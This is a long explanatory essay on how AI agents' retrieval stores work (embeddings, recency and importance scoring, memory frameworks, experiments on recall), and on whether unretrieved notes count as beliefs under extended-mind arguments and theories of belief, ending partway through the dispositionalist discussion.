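# Whether AI agents believe and remember what is in their retrieval stores

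## What is a retrieval store, and what is a standing belief?

A language agent is ordinary software that runs a large language model in a loop. The software gives the model some text, carries out any action specified in the model's reply, records the outcome and starts again. Coding assistants and many customer-service agents work this way. Many agents also keep notes, logs or documents in a retrieval store, a body of text outside the model, and fetch a few items from it for the task at hand. Developers usually call the store the agent's memory, and users talk about what the agent knows or believes about them. Whether those words fit an item that sits unread in the store depends partly on how the system works and partly on what a belief is.

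### The parts of a language agent

The model's weights are the numbers inside it, set by training, that determine how it responds to an input. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, uses "implicit memory" to mean the facts, common sense and associations that the weights hold from the training data. The context window is the text that the model can process at one step. The scaffold is the software around the model that builds its input, runs its tools and manages its store. Each item in the store is an entry.

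Taking a note leaves the weights as they were. The model will produce the same responses to the same inputs after the scaffold saves an entry as it did before, so the entry can affect what the agent does only by getting into the context window. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, put this arrangement into two equations. At step t the agent has an observation o, a task Q and a store M. A retrieval operator R produces a signal m, typically some snippets of text, and the agent's policy π (in practice, the model) then produces an action a:

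m = R(M, o, Q)

a = π(o, m, Q)

The second equation does not include M, so when retrieval is off or returns nothing useful, the action depends only on the observation and the task, no matter how much the store contains.

Some models now have context windows of one or two million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko (2026), in *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, give several reasons not to load everything into them. Models attend well to the beginning and end of a long text but lose information in the middle. Rereading an entire history at every turn costs money and takes time. Facts also go out of date. If a user has moved from Berlin to Lisbon, the system needs a way to handle the old address, and a bigger window does not provide one.

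In *AI Wellbeing*, a philosophical paper on whether such agents could have welfare, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the model to a cerebral cortex and describe the files around it as recording the agent's "beliefs, desires, plans, and observations in natural language". The comparison is useful, but in describing the files this way they assume that the files contain beliefs, which is the question in dispute.

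### One entry, from writing to use

Suppose a company uses an agent as an office assistant to manage its calendars and catering. In March, someone tells the agent that Ortiz, a client, cannot eat peanuts. The model outputs a short note, "Ortiz is allergic to peanuts", and the scaffold saves it with a date.

Next the scaffold indexes the note. An embedding model, a neural network built for this purpose, converts the sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers. Training has shaped the network so that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Some weeks later a cue arrives, meaning a question, task or search text that triggers a retrieval, and the embedding model converts the cue into a vector too. The scaffold compares the cue's vector q with each entry's vector e, most often by cosine similarity:

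cos(q, e) = (q · e) / (|q| |e|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies the vectors' lengths, so that only direction counts. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. For example, if q = (2, 1) and e = (1, 2), the top is 4, each length is the square root of 5, and the similarity is 4/5, or 0.8. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

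The scaffold then sorts the entries by score and copies the text of the top k into the context window. The model reads only this text, not the vectors. If the Ortiz note is included when somebody wants satay, the model can combine it with the knowledge in its weights that satay usually comes with peanut sauce, and suggest another dish.

The table below follows the note through two cues. All the numbers are invented, k is 3, and the store holds only six notes, too few to need a search system in practice.

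| Entry | Similarity to "Does Ortiz have any allergies?" | Similarity to "Order satay for the lunch with Ortiz" |
|---|---|---|
| Ortiz is allergic to peanuts | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Lunch with Ortiz, Thursday 12:30 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| The satay place on Mill Street delivers before noon | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Charge lunch orders to the catering account | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| Ortiz prefers to meet over lunch | 0.50 | 0.55 |
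| Chen is allergic to shellfish | 0.58 | 0.22 |

When asked about allergies, the assistant retrieves the right note first and answers correctly. When told to order satay, it retrieves the time of the lunch, the restaurant and the account to charge. The peanut note ranks fifth and isn't retrieved, so the assistant may well place the order even though no component has malfunctioned. A real embedding model might pick up the link between satay and peanuts and rank the note higher, but any similarity search will face some requests that bear little resemblance to an important note.

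An entry's rank also depends on the other entries in the store. If someone deleted two of the four notes ranked above the peanut note, it would move up to third place and into the window, even though its text and similarity score hadn't changed. Setting k to 5 would also bring it into the window. So it is slightly misleading to ask whether an entry is accessible, as if that depended on the entry alone. It also depends on the cue, on k and on what else the store contains.

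Sheverev and colleagues cite earlier work in which systems that score almost perfectly on conversational recall tests drop to 40–60% when they have to use the same facts in another task, such as navigating websites or planning under constraints. Missed retrieval is only one possible cause of this drop. Still, a developer who tests an agent by quizzing it about its notes is testing the easier of the two cues.

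### Recency, importance and relevance

Similarity need not be the only thing that counts. An influential early design came from Park and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, who built a simulated town, Smallville, with 25 characters run by a language model. Each character had a "memory stream", a running list of short sentences such as "The refrigerator is empty", and a scoring rule to choose which of them the model would see:

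score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Relevance is the cosine similarity just described. For importance, the scaffold prompts the language model, when it creates an entry, to rate how poignant the event is from 1 to 10; cleaning up a room got a 2, and asking one's crush out on a date got an 8. Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of game time since the entry was last retrieved, a half-life of a little under six days. The scaffold rescales each of the three scores to run from 0 to 1 across the store and takes their weighted sum. Park and colleagues set all three weights α to 1 and retrieved as many top-ranked entries as would fit into the window, rather than a fixed k.

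An allergy is a serious matter, but even a high importance rating can leave the note on Ortiz's peanut allergy in fifth place again. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that both allergy notes rate 8 for importance, the lunch appointment 4, the catering account and Ortiz's liking for lunch meetings 3 each, and the satay restaurant 2. Suppose also that the scaffold last retrieved the appointment two hours ago, the restaurant and the account a day ago, the lunch preference three days ago, the peanut note 25 days ago and the note on Chen 700 hours ago. For the satay order, the appointment then scores 2.33, the restaurant 1.80, the account 1.79, the lunch preference 1.50 and the peanut note 1.39. The peanut note has the maximum importance score, but its recency score is close to zero.

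If someone had asked the assistant about Ortiz's allergies the day before the order, that retrieval would have counted as a recent use of the peanut note, raising its score to 2.26 and moving it to second place. Under this rule, what the agent takes into account today depends on what someone asked it yesterday, and an entry becomes harder to retrieve the longer it goes unused. Human recall is somewhat similar, which was part of the design's appeal.

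The memory stream also holds conclusions that the model draws from earlier records. When the importance ratings of recent events total more than 150, which happened two or three times in a simulated day, the scaffold shows the model the latest 100 records and asks for three high-level questions that those records could answer. The scaffold then retrieves entries for each question and has the model draw conclusions, with pointers to the records behind them. It adds these "reflections" to the stream, along with the character's plans. A single store can therefore hold what an agent saw, what it inferred and what it intends to do, all as sentences in the same list.

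### What the systems of 2025 and 2026 do

Sheverev and colleagues report that most retrieval-based memories still use this weighted sum. Variations often add terms. *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of urban travel, keeps recency and importance but matches entries to the situation by keyword, by meaning, and by place and time. Many production systems now use hybrid search, which combines embeddings with a keyword score such as BM25, a standard formula from older search engines. A keyword score would help only a little with the satay order. The cue shares the word "Ortiz" with the peanut note, but also with two other notes, both of which also contain "lunch".

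More has changed in how systems write and maintain their entries. Mem0, a popular open-source framework, uses a language model to extract separate facts from a conversation, drop duplicates and update an old fact when a new one conflicts with it. Zep stores the dates when each fact became true and stopped being true, so the system can still find where a user lived in February after the user has moved. When a note is added to A-MEM, the system rewrites the descriptions and tags of older notes linked to it. Memory-R1 uses reinforcement learning to train a model to choose whether to add, update, delete or do nothing for each new item, and rewards it when later answers are correct. LightMem does much of the maintenance in the background between tasks, an approach modeled on sleep. A sentence in one of these stores may therefore be the result of several edits to what someone originally told the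 agent.

It is hard to say which of the designs works best. Sheverev and colleagues tested eight memory and retrieval systems, including their own, on questions about scientific papers. On the smaller of their two collections, Graphiti, the engine behind Zep, scored clearly higher than the rest, but it passed up to 2.6 million characters of retrieved text to the model for each question. When the researchers limited every system to about 30,000 characters, Graphiti scored lowest, with 5.27 points out of 10, while a plain similarity search scored 7.25, about the same as much more elaborate designs. On the larger collection, adding keyword search made more difference than any other change they tried. The exact ranking deserves some caution, because the team was testing its own system and results on scientific papers may not carry over to office notes. But the effect of the amount of text is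 too large for either problem to explain, so an agent that seems to remember more may simply have been given more of its store to read.

### Three ways for an entry to reach the model

An agent's retrieval policy is the rules and habits that determine when it searches the store, what cue it uses, and how many entries come back. Existing products use one of three arrangements or a mix of them. Each arrangement handles the Ortiz note differently.

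In the simplest arrangement, the scaffold loads a memory file into the window every time, whatever the task. Anthropic describes such a setup for Claude Code, its coding agent. Each session begins with CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that the user has written, and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, of MEMORY.md, a file of notes that the model has written for itself. Longer notes belong in separate topic files, which the model opens only on demand, so Claude Code is a mixed case. If the office assistant worked like this, a line about Ortiz near the top of the main file would be in the window when the satay order arrived, but the same line in a topic file would not. The model may not use a line even when it is in the window. Anthropic warns that the model treats these files as context and may fail to follow them, especially where they are vague or contradict each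 other.

In automatic retrieval, which the worked example uses, the scaffold searches the store before every turn and adds the best matches to the model's input. The model does not control whether this happens. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank quickstart with Agent Development Kit* describes a component for this called PreloadMemoryTool, which puts the retrieved memories into the system instruction, the standing text at the start of the model's input. LangChain, a company that makes widely used software for building agents, calls the general pattern "2-step RAG". RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents and adding them to a prompt.

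In the remaining arrangement, the model has a search tool and decides whether to call it. Google Cloud's version is called LoadMemoryTool, and LangChain calls the arrangement "agentic RAG". Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives an example in which a user wants help with a customer's complaint. The model first outputs a request to list its memory directory. The application, which controls the files, returns two file names, one for customer service guidelines and one for refund policies. The model requests only the guidelines, the application returns the text, and the model drafts its reply. The model chooses by file name, without using vectors or similarity scores.

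Anthropic's software automatically adds an instruction to the model's input to "ALWAYS VIEW YOUR MEMORY DIRECTORY BEFORE DOING ANYTHING ELSE". This makes checking the directory nearly automatic, but the model still chooses which file to open. With a search tool, the satay order could go several ways. The model might not search at all. It might search for satay restaurants and miss the note. Or it might search for "Ortiz dietary requirements" before ordering any food, and the peanut note would then very likely be the first result, as it was for the direct question. Which of these happens depends largely on habits that training has put into the model's weights, which are separate from the store that holds the note.

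### Standing and occurrent belief

People believe many things that they are not thinking about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006, revised 2023) gives the example of Harry, who believes that plaid ties are hideous but seldom thinks about it. When circumstances bring the belief to mind or into use, he holds it occurrently. The rest of the time he still holds it as a standing belief, which philosophers also call dispositional.

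The distinction rests on a more general one between what something tends to do and what it is doing now. "Corina runs a six-minute mile" can be true while Corina is asleep, but only if she would run one under some conditions. Standing beliefs work the same way. Harry's dislike of plaid must be able to show in some situation, perhaps in a shop.

Many philosophers picture belief as a warehouse. On this view, a person has a standing belief when a representation of the fact is in storage, and the belief becomes occurrent when the mind retrieves the representation for use in reasoning or planning. This resembles a language agent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that stores a sentence about the chemical formula of water and consults it when someone asks what water consists of. The view also requires the representation to be ready for use in the inferences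 and decisions to which it is relevant. The man's peanut allergy was relevant to ordering his lunch, but the invented assistant did not retrieve its note about the allergy.

One failure to recall a fact, even a dangerous failure, does not rule out a standing belief, so the assistant may still have one. Suppose a human assistant, Dana, hears about Ortiz's allergy in March. In June she orders the satay without a thought. A colleague says, "Isn't Ortiz allergic to something?" and Dana says at once, "Peanuts. Oh no." Most people would say that she believed it all along and that it slipped her mind.

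Now suppose a temporary worker at the next desk has never heard anything about Ortiz's diet. There is a folder on Ortiz in the cabinet, and if the worker opened it, he would believe what he read there about peanuts. Until then he has only a disposition to believe, meaning a readiness to form a belief he does not yet have. He too would give the right answer under some conditions, such as having a minute with the folder, so the mere existence of such conditions cannot distinguish him from Dana.

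The office agent is like Dana in some ways and like the temporary worker in others. It took in the information itself, wrote it down in its own words, and answers promptly when asked. But its underlying model has not changed since before March, and it has to read the sentence afresh each time, as the temporary worker would. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini favour the comparison with Dana. For agents like those in Smallville, they hold that the best candidate for believing something is having a sentence with that content in the memory stream. Philosophers have argued over a human version of this case, the story of Otto, since well before language agents existed. Otto keeps in a notebook what others keep in their heads. Whether the agent also remembers what it was told in March is a separate question, since human memory comes in several kinds and not all are kinds of belief.

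Suppose the scaffold saves the sentence "Ortiz is allergic to peanuts," and weeks later some cue brings it into the assistant's window. The central question is whether the assistant believes during those weeks that Ortiz is allergic to peanuts, or only has a text from which it would form that belief on reading it. Someone who doubts that language models believe anything can still ask whether, if the agent has a belief about Ortiz while the sentence is in its window, it already had that belief the day before, when the sentence was only in the store.

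## Can notes kept outside a mind be part of what it believes?

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, give the best-known argument that a written note can be a standing belief. They compare two people who hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. She believed that it was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address in the notebook and also walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto too believed the museum was there before he looked it up, and that the notebook was part of what made up his belief.

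### Otto, Inga and the criteria

Clark and Chalmers argue from how beliefs explain actions. Inga walked to 53rd Street because she wanted to see the exhibition and believed that the museum was there. The same explanation fits Otto, and the same kind of explanation fits everything else he does with the notebook during the day. Clark and Chalmers then add a Twin Otto, who is just like Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake, and so walks there instead. Nothing inside the two men differs until they open their notebooks, so if beliefs explain where people walk, the difference between their beliefs must lie in the notebooks.

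This view rests on a general rule, the parity principle, under which something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would readily call the same job thinking when it went on inside the head. The first example was the computer game Tetris. A player can rotate a falling block in the imagination, which takes about a second, or press a button, which takes about a third of that, and players often press the button just to find out whether the block will fit. If a brain implant performed the same rotation as the button, most people would count its work as part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently. They think people ought to use the word "belief" as their view requires, because it would group together cases that work alike, but they do not claim that people already do.

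A notebook must meet certain conditions to count as part of what its owner believes. Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it contains something relevant, he can easily get at the information, and he automatically endorses it when he reads it. He also consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why it is there, but Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether belief requires this. The question matters most when someone else wrote the entry. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later defence of the argument, Clark keeps only the first three conditions. He says that a book in his home library fails to meet them, and so does searching Google on a phone, because people do not automatically trust what they find. Without some such limits, anyone with a phone would count as believing a large part of the internet.

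The criteria can be met to different degrees. Someone who often answers "I don't know" without opening their personal organiser has a weaker claim to believe its contents than Otto has. Clark and Chalmers also imagine Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain. They would say she believes the address if it comes to her slowly, but would hesitate to say this if she had to struggle for it, with mixed results.

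### An agent has no skull

People who disagree about Otto still agree that his notebook is outside his head. An agent has no such obvious boundary, because its weights, context window and store are all data on computers, sometimes on the same computer. The weights are the nearest thing to Inga's memory, since training may have shaped them so that the model can give the museum's address without a store. The stored note "Ortiz is allergic to peanuts" is like an entry in Otto's notebook, because the model has to read it.

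Clark and Chalmers say that it begs the question to dismiss the notebook just because it is outside the head. It is also a mistake to count a store's contents as an agent's beliefs just because the store is inside the agent. Developers often draw the store inside a box marked "agent" on a diagram, but this does not turn its contents into beliefs, just as printing a thermostat's instructions inside its casing would not make the thermostat believe them.

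Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, is closer to an AI agent than Otto is in that he cannot form new memories. He relies on notes, annotated Polaroids and, for the most important facts, tattoos. Clark thinks that these can count as additions to what Leonard believes. A model's weights likewise stay the same while the agent works, so anything the agent needs to keep for months has to go into the store. Leonard is more likely to see some of his records than others, and the same is true of an agent's entries under the three common retrieval arrangements.

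### Testing the three arrangements

A memory file that the scaffold loads into every session is like a tattoo for the agent. It is constantly present and easy to access, because its lines are in the model's window whenever the model acts. The agent's endorsement of the file is a little less secure, since Anthropic warns that Claude may not follow vague or conflicting lines. But because these lines are always loaded, they are a poor test of whether an agent believes what it has not fetched. The separate topic files are a better test, because the model sees their contents only if it opens them.

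Automatic retrieval makes searching constant, but it doesn't ensure that the agent gets the relevant entry. The scaffold searches the store before every turn, whereas Otto takes showers without his notebook. But when Otto opens the notebook in the original story, he finds the address. When the order for satay arrived, the office assistant's scaffold searched the store, and the peanut note was not among the three notes it returned. Searching again with the same words would have returned the same three.

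Clark and Chalmers care most about whether information is easily available when the person needs it. They concede that if Otto's notebook were often missing when it would be useful, its contents could not guide his actions as beliefs do. By this standard, the note about Thursday's lunch is a good candidate for a belief, since the scaffold retrieves it whenever someone mentions lunch with Ortiz. The peanut note is a poor candidate, even though the scaffold searches for it in the same store and in the same way. The criteria therefore have to apply to each entry separately, and an agent might believe some of its notes and not others.

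With a search tool, constancy depends on whether the model uses it. An assistant that looks up a client's dietary requirements before ordering any food behaves like Otto, while one that orders without looking behaves like the owner of the neglected Filofax. Anthropic's standing instruction to check the memory directory first encourages the model to behave like Otto. Access is easy if the model picks the right file or search terms, but it has to pick them without having seen the entry.

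Endorsement works much the same way in both kinds of search. Models generally use what they retrieve, though a cautious one might ask Ortiz's office to confirm a three-year-old note about an allergy. Clark requires only "more-or-less" automatic endorsement, so an occasional check like this would not stop the note from counting as a belief.

### Khan and Lipizzi's experiments

Khan and Lipizzi's *Memory in the Loop* (2026) treats the criteria as an engineering specification and measures agents against it. In the main experiment, a user plans a trip with an agent over six turns. The user states five lasting requirements, such as being vegetarian, in the first three turns, and at the end asks the agent to list them all. By then the agent can no longer see them, because its window holds only the last four messages. The researchers ran four models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family five times in each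 of five conditions.

| Condition | Requirements recalled, of 5 (range of the four models' averages) |
|---|---|
| No store | 0.0 |
| No store, but a warning that earlier messages disappear | 0.0 |
| No store, but an instruction to restate every requirement in each reply | 5.0 |
| A store, with tools for saving and recalling | 3.6–4.8 |
| The same store, with a filter on duplicate writes | 4.8–5.0 |

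The zeros are by design, since those agents had nowhere to get the answer. The agents that restated everything did best, and they had no store, so on a task this small a store is helpful but not necessary. A store does cost less than restating. When Khan and Lipizzi stretched the conversation to 25 turns, restating cost 23–58% more than having no memory, depending on the model, and the filtered store cost 0–26% more.

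In the unfiltered condition, the stores kept all 244 notes that the agents wrote, including every requirement that an agent later failed to list. But an agent that could not see its earlier saves would save the same requirement again in different words, up to four times, and the stores grew to between 7 and 17 entries. Each agent searched once, when the user asked for the list, and the search returned at most eight entries, some of them duplicates. In all 20 runs the agent listed exactly the requirements that appeared in those entries, so the misses came from the retrieval policy, not the stores.

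To test this diagnosis, Khan and Lipizzi had the scaffold compare each new note with its closest match in the store and skip the save if the similarity was 0.70 or higher. The tool reported "saved" either way, so the model couldn't tell when a save was skipped. The filter blocked 109 duplicates, and 18 of 20 runs got full marks. In one of the other two, the agent never tried to save a requirement about heights. In the other, paraphrases that the filter missed and some incidental notes crowded out a requirement. In a later repeat, the smallest model did worse because in some runs it saved the facts but never searched for them.

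If a note counts as a belief because it is available to the agent, then deleting a spare copy of "User is vegetarian" could give the agent a belief about heights, by making room for a note about heights among the eight retrieved. Human memories also interfere with one another, so this strange result may not refute the view, but nobody would expect to gain a belief by forgetting something unrelated.

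A separate experiment tested speed. Khan and Lipizzi read constancy and easy access as a limit on how long a lookup may take. If memory may use a share β of the agent's time, a step of reasoning takes r seconds and a lookup takes c seconds, then the number of lookups the agent can afford per step is

f = (β / (1 − β)) · (r / c)

Suppose a step lasts one second, not counting memory lookups, and lookups may take a tenth of the total time. A store running inside the agent's own program, with an embedding model on the same machine, takes about 0.12 milliseconds per lookup, which allows roughly 950 lookups per step. A cloud store with an embedding model reached over the network takes about 312 milliseconds per lookup, which allows 0.36 lookups per step, or about one every three steps.

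The agents in this experiment sorted 24 security alerts, 12 of them reworded repeats of earlier ones. Whenever the model called for an investigation, the scaffold searched the store for an earlier match and blocked the investigation if it found one. The checks had a total limit of 100 milliseconds per turn, after which investigations went ahead unchecked. The researchers added artificial delays to the lookups. With no added delay, the agents repeated an average of 0.0 of the 12 investigations. With a delay of 30 milliseconds, they repeated 4.0 to 4.4, depending on the model. With a delay of 110 milliseconds, which left no time for even one check, they repeated 7.2.

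The slow store would have given the same correct answers as the fast one, so the damage came entirely from checks that never took place and from the time limit the researchers had chosen. Agents that loaded the store's contents once at the start of each turn repeated only 0.4 to 0.6 investigations. Khan and Lipizzi are mainly concerned with working memory, the information a mind keeps ready during a task, and speed probably matters less for standing belief than for that. By their formula, Otto's notebook is too slow for working memory, and they class it as long-term memory.

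Khan and Lipizzi concede that the trip-planning store fails the criterion of automatic endorsement, because the agents wrote to it throughout but read it only once. They do not claim that it was part of the agents' working memory, with or without the filter. They make that claim only for the alert checker, where the software consults the store before every investigation and acts on the result.

They are right to hold back, but the models seem to have lacked constancy rather than endorsement. The models were instructed to reproduce what they recalled, and they listed every requirement that the search returned. But they didn't have Otto's habit of looking before he acts, which is part of constancy. The alert checker raises a different doubt, because there the scaffold's code does the consulting and the blocking. The model need not accept anything, so the case supports a belief only if the believer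 includes that code.

### Does Otto believe only that the notebook has the address?

Many people respond to the story by saying that Otto at first believes only that the address is in his notebook, and forms a new belief about the street when he looks. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step" and says it is still the most common objection. He replies that one could also describe Inga as believing that her memory holds the address and then consulting it. Nobody does, because the extra step explains nothing. Otto is so used to his notebook that he simply uses it, as Inga simply uses her memory.

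The objection is stronger for an agent with a search tool than for Otto, because the extra step appears in the agent's logs as a request to search its notes. An explanation that mentions the search accurately describes what happened.

The original objection doesn't work when retrieval is automatic, because the model may have no beliefs about the store. A critic can instead make the simpler claim that the agent has no relevant belief until the text arrives, whereas Otto at least remembers that he has a notebook and what it is for.

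The trip-planning results also bear on Clark's reply, which works only if mentioning the notebook adds nothing to the explanation. Without the filter, every store contained all five requirements, so someone predicting the agents' answers from their stores would have expected full marks every time and been wrong in 12 of 20 runs. Predicting those 12 correctly would have required knowing what the search returned. With the filter, the same method would have failed in only one run. Clark's reply is therefore stronger when retrieval is more reliable, and it may be good enough for some agents.

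Clark quotes a related objection from the philosopher Keith Butler, that Otto has to look at something and Inga does not. Clark and Chalmers had already pointed to the Terminator, who sees recalled information displayed in front of him and still seems to be remembering it. The objection is weaker for an AI agent because language models take in everything as input, including the text of their own reasoning from a moment earlier. A note's arrival as text therefore does not show that it came from outside.

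### Is being connected to a mind enough?

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa argue that a close connection to something does not make a thing part of it. They jokingly ask, "Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4?" and answer on Clark's behalf that it was coupled to the mathematician. The nerve cells that make a muscle contract are very closely connected to it but are not part of it. So by this argument, even heavy reliance on his notebook would not show that the notebook is part of Otto's memory.

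They think the kind of process matters instead, and that cognition requires non-derived content, which is meaning that does not depend on convention. The word "dog" means dog because English speakers use it that way, but when a brain state represents a dog, its meaning does not depend on any agreement. The sentences in Otto's notebook have only conventional meaning.

Clark replies that his claim is about the notebook's role in a larger system, and that the notebook on its own is no more a thinker than a single neuron is. He also imagines Martians whose brains store images of printed words and read them later. We would surely count those images as part of the Martians' memory, even though the words have conventional meanings. Adams and Aizawa answer that they required only that a cognitive process involve some non-derived content, not that every part of it have such content.

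In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (not Fred Adams) and Maher deny that the main argument for extended minds infers that something is part of a mind from its connection to one, as the objection alleges. They still think an account is needed of when cognition spreads across a connected system, and they propose that the system as a whole must take responsibility for a distinctive kind of meaningful activity. An assistant that orders satay for a man it has listed as allergic to peanuts does not obviously meet that condition.

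The objection is somewhat weaker when applied to agents. Everyone agrees that Otto was a thinker before he bought a notebook, so the notebook looks like an addition. A language model on its own only produces text, and when it writes "order the satay", the scaffold has to place the order. Anyone who talks about the office assistant as a single agent has already counted the model and the scaffold as one system, so including the retrieval store is a smaller step. Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, also accept that cognition could extend beyond the brain and body and deny only that anyone has shown that it does, so their position allows for a machine in which it does.

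The requirement of non-derived content is a bigger problem for an agent. Otto's brain has such content if anything does, but whether a language model has any is disputed. If it has none, the assistant has no cognitive states by this standard, and there is no mind for the store to extend. Khan and Lipizzi do not claim to answer Adams and Aizawa with their measurements, and their conclusion is for readers who already define memory by what it does.

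### The details of human memory

Human memory has many features that notebooks lack. For example, people recall the first and last items on a list better than the middle ones, and they group items into chunks. Clark reports that Adams and Aizawa doubt science will find any such regularities that cover people together with all their notebooks, photo albums and tattoos.

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, compares the embedded view, on which thinking depends heavily on objects around the thinker, with the extended view, on which some of those objects are part of the thinking. He argues that if both explain the same facts, we should prefer the embedded view because it changes less of what we already accept, and he thinks the extended view often explains less. He also warns against inferring that something is part of a process because we need to know about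 it to understand the process. For example, nobody can fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy in the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

Clark concedes that notebook entries do not change while they are stored, whereas the brain constantly reorganises and merges memories. He thinks this does not matter as long as the information guides Otto's reasoning and action in the same way when he retrieves it. He points out that for years many scientists pictured human memory as something like stored text, and nobody concluded that people could not think.

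In Power's short story *The Notebook*, about an Otto who has moved his notes to a laptop, Inga points out that his entries neither fade nor change when he recalls them. When Otto says that his nephew could write a program to compress or delete the entries he never looks up, Inga asks why he would bother.

Software of roughly that kind now exists. Entries in Smallville fade with disuse, and Mem0 and A-MEM revise old notes. Models also have trouble with the middle of a long text, which is a little like people's trouble with the middle of a list. The objection is weaker for an agent than for Otto, though not because of these resemblances. Otto is human, so it is reasonable to ask whether his notebook works like human memory, but nobody has shown that an agent needs a humanlike memory to believe anything.

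Rupert's preference for the conservative view is also harder to apply here. The conservative choice for people is to treat the organism as the thinker, but agents have no settled practice to conserve, since people use a product's name sometimes for the model and sometimes for the whole system. Rupert's demand for a better explanation still applies fully to agents. An engineer who wants to know why the assistant ordered satay will look at what the search returned, and can explain the order without mentioning beliefs.

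A defender of the extended view could reply that most people who deal with the assistant will never see its search results, so they need a simpler way to predict what it will do. That is fair, and "it knows about the peanuts" is simple. But a colleague who relied on that description would not repeat the warning when asking for satay, and Ortiz might be given peanut sauce.

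## What do the main theories of belief say about an unretrieved note?

Even if a retrieval store is part of an agent, not everything in it has to be a belief, just as a person's head contains half-remembered songs as well as beliefs. But if Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right that the best candidate for an agent's belief is a sentence in its memory stream, the office assistant has believed since March that Ortiz is allergic to peanuts.

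They defend the claim by arguing that nearly all the main theories of belief allow language agents to have beliefs. Their main example is a Smallville character whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party. The scaffold passed this goal to the planning step, along with a summary of important events, and the character then invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. Those conversations are hard to explain without mentioning the party. But in this case the sentence about the party reached the model. The same theories may have different implications for a sentence that stays in the store, and the peanut note is a good test because only some cues retrieve it.

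### Representationalism and the belief box

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have a mental representation of it that plays a certain causal role. Philosophers often call this having a sentence in the "belief box", where the box is a metaphor for the role. Most philosophers of mind accept some version of this view, as Schwitzgebel acknowledges in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), where he defends a different one.

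Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use three conditions for belief from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Beliefs must be capable of being true or false, they must have causal powers, and the generalisations of everyday psychology must be largely true of them. The entries in an agent's memory stream seem to meet all three. An English sentence can be true or false, its presence in the stream affects what the agent does, and people can reason about the agent's behaviour from the content of its entries. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that these agents think in English.

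The peanut note is true or false, but its causal powers are harder to assess. It may have the power to change a lunch order while still in the store, just as a match in its box has the power to light a fire. But the page in the temporary worker's filing cabinet has this kind of power too, since it would change his order if he read it. If that were enough for belief, people would believe the unread pages in every folder within reach.

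The generalisations of everyday psychology are a stricter test of belief. For example, people who believe a dish would harm a guest, and who want the guest to be well, generally don't serve it. The assistant, which hasn't retrieved its peanut note, orders the satay. But Fodor requires only that such generalisations be largely true of a whole class of states, so an agent whose notes are usually retrieved when they matter could meet his condition, with the peanut note as an exception.

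Functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, could either accept or deny that the unretrieved peanut note is a belief. As Schwitzgebel describes their position, the relevant role may be that of the particular state or the one that states of its type typically play. A heart that cannot pump is still a heart because hearts usually pump, and the note might likewise be a belief because of what stored notes usually do. If the note's own role matters instead, it plays only part of the role of a belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that psychofunctionalists, who take the role from the scientific study of human minds, may deny that language agents have any beliefs.

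In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) explain that a pattern of activity in a neural network represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the network uses the information. Researchers test whether the network uses the information by altering the pattern and checking whether the output changes to match. The same test is simpler to run on a store, because anyone can edit the text. If someone changes "peanuts" to "sesame" in the note, the assistant will answer "sesame" when asked about Ortiz's allergies, but it will place the same satay order as before, because it doesn't use the note when ordering.

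A further problem with treating the store as a belief box is that the memory stream also holds plans, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's candidate for a desire is a sentence in the same stream of the form "You desire that ...". Being in the store therefore doesn't make a sentence a belief. If a sentence there is a belief, that is because the model would treat it on reading it as a report of how things are, rather than as a goal, a joke or a line from a play. So even a representationalist has to ask what the agent is disposed to do with an entry.

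### Dispositionalism and in-between cases

Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to have the right set of tendencies, whatever produces them. For Robert Stalnaker, it is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. Ruth Barcan Marcus similarly holds that believers are disposed to act as if what they believe were so, given their desires, needs and circumstances.

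Suppose the assistant wants Ortiz to have a safe lunch. If he is allergic to peanuts, ordering satay would tend to defeat that desire, yet the assistant is disposed to order it. By Stalnaker's standard, this counts against belief. But the assistant is also disposed to say "peanuts" to anyone who asks, which would help keep Ortiz safe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that a sentence in the memory stream comes with the right kinds of verbal and nonverbal dispositions. With the peanut note, the assistant has the verbal ones but lacks an important nonverbal one, and neither Stalnaker's definition nor Marcus's gives a way to weigh them against each other.

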